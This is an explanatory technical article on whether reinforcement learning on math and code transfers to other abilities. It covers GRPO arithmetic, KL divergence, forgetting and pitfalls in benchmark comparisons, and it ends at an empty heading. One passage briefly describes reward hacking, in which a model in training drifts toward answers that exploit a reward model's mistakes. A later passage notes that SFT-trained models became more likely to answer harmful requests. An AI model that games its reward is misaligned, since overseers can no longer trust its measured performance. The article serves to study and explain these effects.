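# Limits and failures of transfer from reinforcement learning on math and code

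## Training on math and code, and what transfer means

Many language models undergo reinforcement learning on math and code late in their training. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. This greatly raises scores on competition mathematics and programming. Its effect on other abilities, such as recalling facts, following directions, writing a story or admitting ignorance, is less settled. Researchers call this transfer, meaning the effect of training on performance at tasks outside that training, which can be positive, zero or negative.

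### From base model to reasoning model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. The Chinese developer DeepSeek pretrained its DeepSeek-V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The resulting base model continues text fluently but has not been trained to answer questions.

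Developers usually turn a base model into an instruct model, which answers requests and follows directions. They first use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training the model to imitate good answers to a set of requests. Reinforcement learning often follows. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

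Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, and rewards the model being trained only when the check finds its answer correct. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name, using it for a final training stage. By 2026, RLVR was a standard way to train models for reasoning, according to *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026).

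RLVR works together with the chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. To train DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues skipped SFT and rewarded a base model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer inside the required markers. Over training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew steadily longer, with more checking and more second attempts, although no one had supplied examples of either. A model that has learned to write a long chain of thought before answering is called a reasoning model.

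Math and code became the usual training domains because answers are easy to check exactly. A program can compare a final number with the known answer, or run submitted code against a set of tests, millions of times without a human reader. Developers put some effort into keeping the check simple. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used a language model to rewrite math problems so that every answer became an integer. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new problem asks for a + b + c.

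A fixed rule is also harder to exploit than a learned reward model. A reward model makes mistakes, and a model in training can drift towards answers that exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. For this reason, Guo and colleagues did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, and they name writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build. A program can also check constraints on the output, such as a required format, which *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists as another kind of verifiable reward. Lambert and colleagues trained on precise instructions of this sort alongside math.

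### One step of GRPO

The usual algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a second network to estimate how well the model should do on each problem. GRPO instead estimates this by having the model answer the same problem several times.

Take one problem and a group of eight answers. The checker gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how much the eight rewards differ among themselves, is √(2 × 6)/8, or about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, and the result is the answer's advantage:

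- for a correct answer, (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ +1.73;
- for a wrong answer, (0 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ −0.58.

The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make the two correct answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to their advantages. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether it was part of the decisive step or a detour. The advantages sum to zero over the group, apart from rounding, so each one reflects how an answer did relative to the model's other attempts at the same problem.

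The balance shifts with difficulty, as the same arithmetic shows for other results:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

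The algorithm strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard problem and strongly penalizes a rare failure on an easy one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies the division by the standard deviation as a bias because it weights problems unequally according to their difficulty. A variant of the algorithm leaves it out.

In the top and bottom rows, where the eight answers are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards the strength of a problem's update is proportional to the standard deviation, so the update is strongest when the answers split evenly. Using recorded success rates on more than 215,000 math problems, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight are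 unanimous. A problem that the model solves one time in twenty will produce eight wrong answers in about two groups out of three (0.95 to the eighth power is 0.66). Some systems, including *DAPO*, discard unanimous groups and sample replacements.

RLVR therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. This has fed a dispute about whether the training teaches new abilities or elicits ones the model already has. The experiments in *DeepSeekMath* suggested elicitation. After reinforcement learning, a majority vote over several sampled answers was right more often, but the chance that at least one of the samples was right did not improve. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes later results on both sides, including one in which the trained model found solutions that the base model had not produced. The dispute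 matters for transfer because a model that has only become more consistent on math problems may have gained little that it can use elsewhere.

This kind of reward also leaves out a lot. A lucky guess and a careful derivation both earn 1, as do a clear answer and an ugly one, provided the checker can find the result. A reply of "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a confident error, and in the group above it would also receive −0.58. Style, following the details of a request, and honesty about uncertainty do not affect the reward unless a developer adds a separate reward for them. Training may still change all of these, because it updates parameters that the model uses for every task, but the reward provides no signal for how they should change.

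### How far the model has moved

The usual measure of how much training has changed a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities two models assign to the same answers. It is the average of log(π(answer)/π_ref(answer)) over answers drawn from the trained model π, where π_ref is a reference model, usually the model before training. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as those probabilities become more different.

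For a sense of scale, suppose a question has only two possible answers and training raises the probability of the right one from 0.25 to 0.75. The KL divergence is then 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.25) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.75), or about 0.55.

GRPO in its original form subtracts a multiple of this quantity from the objective, so moving away from the reference benefits the model only if the gain in reward exceeds the penalty. Developers have since weakened or removed this penalty. The multiple was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1-Zero, where Guo and colleagues also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty stopped measuring distance from the starting model after the first replacement. *DAPO* dropped the penalty altogether, on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of thought will move far from its starting point anyway.

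KL divergence is limited evidence about transfer. It measures how much a model's output distribution has changed, but not whether the change is an improvement. It is also an average over a set of prompts. During RLVR those prompts are the training problems, so a small divergence doesn't show how much the model has changed on other prompts, such as a request for a poem.

### Three outcomes outside the training domain

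In-domain tasks are the kind a model was trained on, and all other tasks are out-of-domain. People who report that math training "does not generalize" may mean that out-of-domain scores stayed the same, fell, or rose less than in-domain scores.

One stage in the training of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, shows all three outcomes. Guo and colleagues published scores from before and after a round of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. Accuracy on AIME rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. The score on IF-Eval, which tests instructions that a program can verify, barely changed, from 71.7 to 72.0. On two tests in which a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests, the score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and fell from 77.0 to 73.2 on ArenaHard. These figures come from a single training run, so the 3.8-point drop on ArenaHard is weak evidence of real harm. But someone who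 looked at only one of the three out-of-domain tests would reach a different conclusion about the training depending on which test they chose.

Forgetting, the loss of an ability the model had before, can be much starker. *DeepSeekMath* reports an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained first on 400 billion tokens of code and then on 150 billion tokens of math. Its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, fell from 25.0% after the code stage to 12.2% after the math stage, the same as before the code stage. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 25.0% to 36.2% during the math stage. Training on the code and math mixed in one stage gave a HumanEval score of 29.3%. All of this was continued pretraining on text, not reinforcement learning, so it illustrates forgetting but doesn't show that RLVR causes it.

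An out-of-domain gain that is smaller than the in-domain gain differs from both of these cases because the model has still improved. It counts as a failure only if one expects skill at math to carry over in full, and there was little reason to expect that.

Papers also differ in what they count as "out of domain". *DeepSeekMath* applies the label to every benchmark except the two whose problems it trained on. It reports that reinforcement learning improved scores on all of these benchmarks, but they were also tests of mathematics. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reserves "cross-domain" for tasks with substantially different tools, states or goals, such as going from online shopping to mathematical problem solving. A model that transfers well by *DeepSeekMath*'s definition may therefore not transfer at all to tasks that are cross-domain in this stricter sense.

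### Narrow experiments and commercial models

Open experiments typically train a model on one domain and test it on others. Liu and colleagues study models that act over many steps in simulated environments. They train a model in one environment at a time and evaluate it in the remaining three. In their preliminary runs, scores rose in the training environment but dropped in the unseen ones. Because the researchers control what the model trains on, this kind of experiment can isolate the effect of narrow training.

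Commercial developers have no reason to train so narrowly. Guo and colleagues say that R1-Zero's focus on reasoning limited its writing and open-domain question answering, and DeepSeek built R1 to fix this. After the reasoning stage, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on a mixture of reasoning and other data, then ran a second round of reinforcement learning that added general requests and learned preference rewards. The model's AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 during that second round. Testing only the finished R1 on conversation would therefore mostly show the effect of training on conversation, rather than transfer from math and code.

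Few developers disclose even this much. Lambert and colleagues noted that, as of November 2024, no developer of a top 50 model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released the data used after pretraining. Tests of finished models still show a buyer or a regulator what a system can do, but they cannot separate the effects of math training from those of the developer's later fixes. Some studies fall in between. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares more than 20 reasoning models with openly available parameters, and finds that gains in math carry over to other domains in some models but not in others.

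Does this uneven transfer show that a model can learn to plan competently in the domain it trained on and still plan incompetently everywhere else? Planning here means choosing a sequence of actions by their expected effects on a goal.

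## Setting up a fair comparison before and after training

Researchers studying transfer score a model before and after training and report the difference. That difference depends partly on choices that have little to do with the training: which model serves as the baseline, which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) they report, how a program finds the answer in the model's output, and how many answers it scores. Researchers comparing two training methods must also decide what to hold equal between them. Poor choices can hide real forgetting or create the appearance of it.

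*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, by Maggie Huan, Yuetai Li and colleagues, illustrates these choices well because it lists every model's score on every test.

### An audit and a controlled experiment

Huan and colleagues used twelve benchmarks in three groups of four. The math group has the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, MATH500 and OlympiadBench. The "other reasoning" group covers graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), programming (LiveCodeBench), healthcare exams (HeadQA) and planning (ACPBench). The "non-reasoning" group has IFEval and three benchmarks that cover answering questions about a passage in a dialogue (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO) and telling factual text from made-up text (HaluEval).

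The team first audited existing open reasoning models by comparing each with the model it started from. By the team's own index, all nine models in their summary trained by SFT got worse on the non-reasoning group, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning got better.

Those models differ in size, data and origin, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base in three ways on the same 47,000 math problems. One run used GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. In the other two, the model imitated solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that reached the right answer. One of these runs used "think" solutions, which included a long chain of thought, and the other used "no-think" solutions, which did not.

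| Average score | Before | After RL | After SFT (think) | After SFT (no-think) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.2 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 | 44.1 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 | 29.0 |

These averages are calculated from the individual scores. The paper's printed average for the RL model on other reasoning is 60.0, but the four scores (57.7, 40.6, 65.4 and 40.2) average 51.0. The model's lead over SFT is therefore about 6 points, rather than the 15 suggested by the printed average.

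Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on math generalizes well to other domains, while SFT often makes a model forget general abilities. The non-reasoning row looks like strong support for this conclusion, but the strength of that support depends on the index, baseline, answer format and training settings.

### The Transferability Index

The team defined a Transferability Index to compare models. For each benchmark, they computed the relative gain, (after − before)/before, then averaged these gains within each group of benchmarks. The index for non-reasoning tasks is that group's average divided by the math average, times 100. A positive value means positive transfer, and 100 means non-reasoning scores grew by the same proportion as math scores.

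For the RL model in the controlled experiment, the calculation is as follows:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 3.28 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 3.09 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 0.45 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 0.21 |
| Math average | | | 1.76 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.82 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 0.09 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 0.01 |
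| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 0.14 |
| Non-reasoning average | | | 0.52 |

Dividing 0.52 by 1.76 gives an index of about 29. But CoQA alone accounts for 88% of the non-reasoning gain. Without it, the average relative gain is 0.08 and the index is about 5. The other three scores rose by 4 points on average, so there is still some positive transfer, but an index of 29 greatly overstates it.

CoQA dominates because even a small improvement is a large relative gain when the starting score is low. In a more extreme case, the audit's highest non-reasoning index, 104.5, belongs to Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL, a small model trained by reinforcement learning. Its CoQA score rose from 0.3 to 1.3 and its HaluEval score from 1.1 to 2.1, while its MC-TACO and IFEval scores fell slightly. Its starting model scored zero on both AIME contests, so the relative gain on them is undefined. Leaving out those contests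 reproduces the published index.

Because the index divides by the gain on math, it can also make a model that lost more on non-reasoning tasks look better. The no-think SFT model had an average relative loss of 0.45 on non-reasoning tasks and a gain of only 0.18 on math, so its index is −250. The think SFT model lost more on non-reasoning tasks, 0.65, but its index is only −41 because it gained 1.57 on math.

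A large math gain can hide a lot of forgetting in the same way. In the audit, LIMO-32B (trained by SFT) and DAPO-Qwen-32B (trained by reinforcement learning) have almost the same non-reasoning index, −6.7 and −6.8, but LIMO-32B's average score fell by 3.3 points and DAPO-Qwen-32B's fell by 14.4, with a 24-point drop on IFEval. The larger drop looks like substantial forgetting after reinforcement learning, although the baseline is a little suspicious because the base model scores higher on IFEval (83.8) than the instruct model of the same size (79.1).

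One of the five positive indices for reinforcement learning also appears to be wrong. The paper gives General-Reasoner-Qwen3-14B an index of 38.9, but the index calculated from the model's published scores is about −6.5. For all these reasons, it is safer to compare the scores on each benchmark than to rely on the index.

### Base or instruct model as the baseline

All six reinforcement learning models in the audit started from base models. Seven of the nine SFT models started from instruct models, whose scores on tests of conversation and instruction following had much further to fall.

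The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scores 47.4 on IFEval, and its instruct model scores 80.0. SimpleRL-7B, which other researchers trained from the base model by reinforcement learning, scores 48.4. OpenThinker2-7B, which its developers trained from the instruct model by SFT, scores 47.7. The two finished models follow instructions about equally well on this test, but the audit counts a gain of 1 point for the first and a loss of 32 for the second because they started from different models. Both numbers are correct, and the 32-point loss should matter to a developer who already has the instruct model. But the contrast between them is weak evidence about how reinforcement learning compares with SFT.

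The controlled experiment avoids this problem because all three runs share a starting model, but base models are hard to score consistently. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same Qwen3-14B-Base and got 77.8 on MATH500 and 54.7 on HaluEval, where Huan and colleagues got 60.4 and 35.7. These gaps of 17 and 19 points, for one unchanged model, are larger than most of the effects that transfer studies report. The RL model's 40.7 on HaluEval is a gain over the 35.7 baseline but would look like a loss against 54.7. Scores from different set-ups should not really be mixed like this, but the example shows how much a claimed improvement can depend on the "before" score.

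### Failures of format

Some of the base model's low scores were probably due to badly formatted answers. HaluEval questions have two options, so guessing should score about 50%. The base model scored 35.7%, and the two SFT models scored 2.3% and 3.3%. A model that had only lost knowledge would fall towards 50%, so scores near zero suggest that the scoring program usually failed to find a valid answer in the output.

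The finished Qwen3-14B, which can answer with or without a chain of thought, provides better evidence. Huan and colleagues tested it both ways:

| Benchmark | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 44.1 | 2.6 |
| MC-TACO | 74.9 | 66.1 |
| IFEval | 90.5 | 42.9 |
| HaluEval | 70.7 | 5.5 |

The parameters are identical in both columns, so forgetting cannot explain the difference in scores. The thinking text may have made some answers worse, or the scoring program may have mishandled it. The think SFT model's scores on CoQA, IFEval and HaluEval (1.7, 42.3 and 2.3) are close to those in the right-hand column.

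The RL model's rise on CoQA, from 10.0 to 28.2, is hard to interpret. The model may have become better at following a dialogue, or it may have learned to give a short answer and stop. Rescoring the base model with a few correctly formatted answers in the prompt would help separate the two. If its score rose to 28 without RL, the RL model's gain came mostly from learning the answer format.

Ren and colleagues deleted the thinking text before scoring IFEval, which removed one source of error. With this scoring, their SFT model got 68.9, up from 64.2 for its base model. They also trained for much longer, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the whole difference from the earlier result.

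Some of the SFT failures were not artifacts of scoring. The no-think model scored only 41.4 on IFEval, although the solutions it imitated had no long chain of thought. In one example, Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email and told the model to repeat the request word for word first, with nothing before it. The RL model did so. The SFT model began by discussing the request, which broke the rule, then went round in circles for more than 3,000 tokens and never wrote the email.

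### Matching the data and the length of training

All three runs in the controlled experiment used the same problems, but the SFT and RL models learned from different answers. The SFT models imitated Qwen3-32B's solutions, going through them one and a half times. The RL model trained on its own attempts for 140 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, or about 1.1 million answers in total. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters, was also fifty times higher for SFT.

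The source of the training solutions can reverse the result. Ren and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 20,000 math problems with solutions from different sources. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 37.5 to 55.1 with checked long-form solutions from Qwen3-32B, but fell to 20.4 with human-written solutions of mixed quality. Someone who ran only the second experiment could easily conclude that SFT on math damages programming ability.

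The choice of checkpoint also matters. After one pass through the good solutions, Ren and colleagues saw much the same pattern as Huan and colleagues, with large gains in math, small gains in some other kinds of reasoning, and losses on IFEval and open-ended requests. They kept training for eight passes in total, and several scores outside math fell, recovered, and ended above the base model's level. The model's answers were longest around when its scores were lowest. Huan and colleagues stopped after one and a half passes, so their SFT models may have been in the middle of this dip.

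More training does not always help. The smallest model Ren and colleagues trained, with 1.7 billion parameters, showed marginal gains or losses even at late checkpoints. InternLM2.5-20B's IFEval score fell from 51.1 before training to 46.9 at the end. When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, held it constant, and doubled the number of passes, even math scores eventually dropped. The SFT models also became more likely to answer harmful requests. The best stopping point depends on what training comes next. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that early SFT checkpoints can be better starting points for later reinforcement learning.

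Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems, with the same number of parameter updates as SFT. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, and results on general abilities were mixed. Ren and colleagues don't claim that SFT is the better method, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward. But the result makes it hard to generalize the ranking of the two methods in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

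### How many answers and how many runs

An AIME contest has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Huan and colleagues averaged ten attempts at each problem, or 300 attempts per contest. The RL model beat the think SFT model by 3.7 points on the 2024 contest and 1.0 on the 2025 contest, which is about 11 and 3 more correct attempts. Repeated attempts reduce the luck in sampling answers, but they don't add problems. If a model solves about half of such problems, its score on 30 of them estimates its accuracy on similar contests with a standard error of up to 9 points.

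The team took one answer to each of IFEval's 541 prompts, so a score near 70% has a standard error of roughly 2 points. The RL model's rise from 69.2 to 70.0 is therefore indistinguishable from no change, but the SFT models' losses of about 27 points are far too large to be noise.

None of this accounts for variation between training runs, where the same recipe can produce a somewhat different model when the random seed changes. Huan and colleagues report only one model per recipe. Ren and colleagues repeated their main SFT run with three seeds and found fairly stable scores, but we can't infer from this how stable the RL result is.

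### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Even with these problems, there are reasons to expect reinforcement learning to do less damage. Huan and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each trained model and the base model:

| Prompts | After RL | After SFT (no-think) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.084 | 0.372 |
| IFEval | 0.019 | 0.283 |

The RL model moved less than the SFT model on both, even though the team had switched off the KL penalty. Its change was also more specific to math. It moved less than a quarter as far on IFEval prompts as on math problems, while the SFT model moved three quarters as far.

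The team also measured how far the models' average internal activations had shifted along their two main directions of variation. This measure was less informative. On non-reasoning tasks, the shift was almost the same for the RL model (36.9) and the think SFT model (38.2), even though their average scores were 53.2 and 21.1.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed an explanation for why reinforcement learning changes a model's output less than SFT does. Most tasks have many acceptable answers. Reinforcement learning makes some of the model's own answers more likely, so it tends to settle on correct answers that the model already gave fairly often. SFT pulls the model towards whatever answers the teacher wrote.

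Suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 0.4, correct answer B with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and scales up the others proportionally, A rises to 0.8 and B to 0.2. The KL divergence from the starting model is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69. If the model instead learns to imitate a teacher who always writes B, the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30. Both trained models are always right, but the second one's divergence is more than three times as large. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that removing the wrong answers in this way makes a model always right with the smallest possible KL divergence. Under simplifying assumptions, they also prove that reinforcement learning converges to the closest always-correct model that the network can represent.

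Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on math, science questions and the use of software tools. They did dozens of runs with different settings, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. As the model improved at the new task, its scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on math.

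The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in this forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image classifier. (They averaged over the starting model's answers instead of the trained model's, but in the classifier the reverse direction did almost as well.) In the classifier, they could also calculate which correct labels would require the least change. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that forgetting depends on how far the model moves, and that reinforcement learning is just one way to keep that distance small.

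GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that might keep the distance small. It trains on the model's own answers, which researchers call on-policy training, and it penalizes wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers behaved like GRPO, and a method that penalized wrong answers from another model behaved like SFT. They concluded that on-policy training kept the distance small.

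Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) challenged that conclusion in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They trained small models to match the word-by-word probabilities of larger ones, using text written by either the small model or the large one, and kept everything else the same. The source of the text had little effect on forgetting, but the learning rate had a large effect. Average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times higher.

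The two results can be reconciled if on-policy text helps only when the training target is also close to the starting model. In this kind of training, the small model is trained to match the large one regardless of which model wrote the text, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model towards its own correct answers. Piskorz and colleagues did not compare SFT with reinforcement learning directly, so their experiment doesn't rule out a real difference between them.

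This raises a question about Huan and colleagues' experiment, where SFT used the same learning rate that caused the heavy forgetting here. But learning rates are not directly comparable between SFT and reinforcement learning, and Ren and colleagues found that a lower rate worsened the already poor transfer from their one-pass SFT run. The comparison in *RL's Razor* is less vulnerable to this problem because it covered many settings for each method.

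Other work supports parts of the explanation and qualifies others. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simple classifier, that SFT can cause forgetting even when every example is correct, because the model also learns the examples' style. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) finds that safety and helpfulness decline as a fine-tuned model's KL divergence from its starting point grows, and that larger models lose less. But *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that KL divergence does not fully predict forgetting. In its experiments, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits than SFT did, but the model also learned the new task more slowly, so some of the advantage may come from having learned less. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that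 limiting KL divergence on a new task protects an old one only if the two tasks' data are similar enough.

Reinforcement learning probably causes less forgetting than SFT as people commonly run the two. The evidence that this difference is inherent to the methods is weaker, and DAPO-Qwen-32B's scores are a reason not to assume that any particular RL model has kept its old abilities.

### A checklist for reading a transfer claim

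- Find out whether the "before" model is a base or an instruct model, and compare two methods only if they started from the same one.
- Read the raw scores for each benchmark. If dropping one benchmark changes the conclusion, the claim is really about that benchmark.
- Compare low scores with the score from guessing. If a model does worse than chance, look at its actual outputs before concluding that it lacks the ability.
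- Check how the scoring program treats thinking text, and whether it applied the same rule before and after training.
- When a study compares SFT with reinforcement learning, look for several learning rates and several checkpoints, and check who wrote the SFT solutions.
- Count the questions and the separate training runs, and ignore differences smaller than the noise.

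## Checking other kinds of reasoning

A model that improves at math does not necessarily improve at solving logic puzzles, reading tables or predicting what a program will print. Huan and colleagues found gains on other reasoning tests after reinforcement learning on math, but they trained on no other domain. Other teams have trained copies of one model on different domains, so their results show more clearly when training on one kind of reasoning improves another.

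### Six domains, one at a time

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces GURU, a collection of 92,000 automatically checkable problems in math, code, science, logic, simulation and tabular reasoning. The logic problems include Zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues which person has which pet, house and so on, and ARC-AGI, where the solver infers a rule from a few colored grids. In simulation problems, the solver predicts a program's output, or works out what input it received, without running it. In tabular problems, the solver answers questions about tables.

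For their controlled experiment, Cheng and colleagues drew 3,000 problems from each domain and ran GRPO on each set separately, starting from the Qwen2.5-7B base model. One more run used all 18,000 problems. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, relative to the base model:

| Trained on | Math | Code | Science | Logic | Simulation | Tabular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 17.0 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
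| Code | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Science | 16.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logic | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Simulation | 13.4 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Tabular | 11.5 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 23.2 |
| All six | 19.5 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 21.7 |

No number in the table is negative. Math training added 1.5 points on logic, which is close to nothing. The paper's text mentions "sharp performance drops" when math specialists face other domains, and Cheng says in a university news article, MBZUAI's *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning*, that math training brought no reasoning improvement on logic. Neither statement means that the controlled runs did damage.

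Cheng and colleagues conclude that math, code and science benefit easily from training on other domains, while logic, simulation and tabular tasks need their own training data. Logic fits this conclusion best. Training on logic data raised logic scores by 25.4 points, while training on the other five domains raised them by 2.5 on average. Tabular tasks fit less well, because they gained 4.3 points on average from other domains, about as much as code did (4.2). Science data raised science scores less than data from any other domain did, but the team tested science on only 200 questions during training, so differences of 3 or 4 points in those scores could easily be noise.

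Training on other domains also helped much more with easier math and code benchmarks, such as MATH500 and HumanEval, than with harder ones, such as AIME and LiveCodeBench. The 32-billion-parameter model showed a very similar pattern, with somewhat more transfer to tabular tasks.

The team tested each model every ten steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average across all the tests. This makes losses in performance harder to see, because if a model's out-of-domain scores collapsed late in training, the team would probably have reported an earlier checkpoint.

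### Training on harder math

A second experiment suggests that such collapses do happen. Developers often remove easy problems before training, which makes sense for GRPO because a problem that the model always solves contributes nothing to the update. Cheng and colleagues trained the 7B base model for 200 steps on either their full set of math problems or a filtered set of mostly harder ones:

| Test | Full math set | Harder math set | Difference |
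|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.8 | 78.6 | +2.8 |
| AMC (contest math) | 52.1 | 58.4 | +6.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 21.7 | +5.9 |
| HumanEval (easier code) | 82.3 | 73.1 | −9.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (harder code) | 11.1 | 10.7 | −0.4 |
| HiTab (easier tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt (harder tables) | 32.0 | 35.5 | +3.5 |

With the harder problems, accuracy dropped sharply on HumanEval after about 100 steps and on HiTab after about 150. HumanEval has 164 problems, so 9.2 points is about 15 of them. The drop shows that a developer who chooses training problems by math scores alone can give up some of a model's ability in other areas without noticing. It doesn't show that the second model became worse at programming than its base model, because both columns describe models trained on math.

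### What a near-zero puzzle score means

In the GURU paper, Cheng and colleagues trained a model called GURU-7B on the whole mixed collection and compared it on Zebra puzzles with three models that other teams had trained from the same base. GURU-7B scored 39.4. Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL, both trained on math, scored 1.0 and 0.6. General-Reasoner, trained on a broader range of science and technical questions, scored 0.1.

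This table leaves out the base model, so it can't show whether math training destroyed an ability to solve puzzles. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the same base model on ZebraLogicBench, a different set of Zebra puzzles. It scored 0.27, which suggests it had almost no such ability to lose.

Scores this low also don't show that a model can't do the reasoning. The GURU test gives partial credit, and the team's training puzzles have between 10 and 15 objects. If the test puzzles are similar, filling in the grid at random would get roughly 7% to 10% of it right. Scores of 1 or less suggest that the models mostly didn't give answers the scoring program could read.

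Li and colleagues' other results support the same conclusion. The base model's score on ZebraLogicBench rose from 0.27 to 21.5 with training on math problems, to 31.2 with training on code, and to 34.6 with training on similar grid puzzles. The instruct model scored 31.5 without this training. Code problems contain no Zebra puzzles, so most of the rise must come from something more general, such as learning to finish an answer in the expected form.

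Scores also depend on the template, the fixed text placed around each question. One model, trained on a different kind of puzzle, scored 30.7 on ZebraLogicBench with the template from its training and 0.56 with the standard Qwen template. GURU-7B's lead over the math-trained models therefore overstates the difference in their reasoning.

Knights-and-knaves puzzles give better evidence that some skills need their own training data. Each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the base model scored 17.9 on these puzzles. It scored 26.7 after math training, 13.9 after code training and 94.3 after training on the puzzles. After training on grid puzzles, which also test logic, it scored 16.6, so logic doesn't seem to be a single skill.

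In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much the same with Qwen3-4B-Base. Its accuracy on knights-and-knaves puzzles rose from about 21% to 97.7% after training on those puzzles, but only to between 26% and 33% after training on math, science or other puzzles.

### Failures inside mathematics

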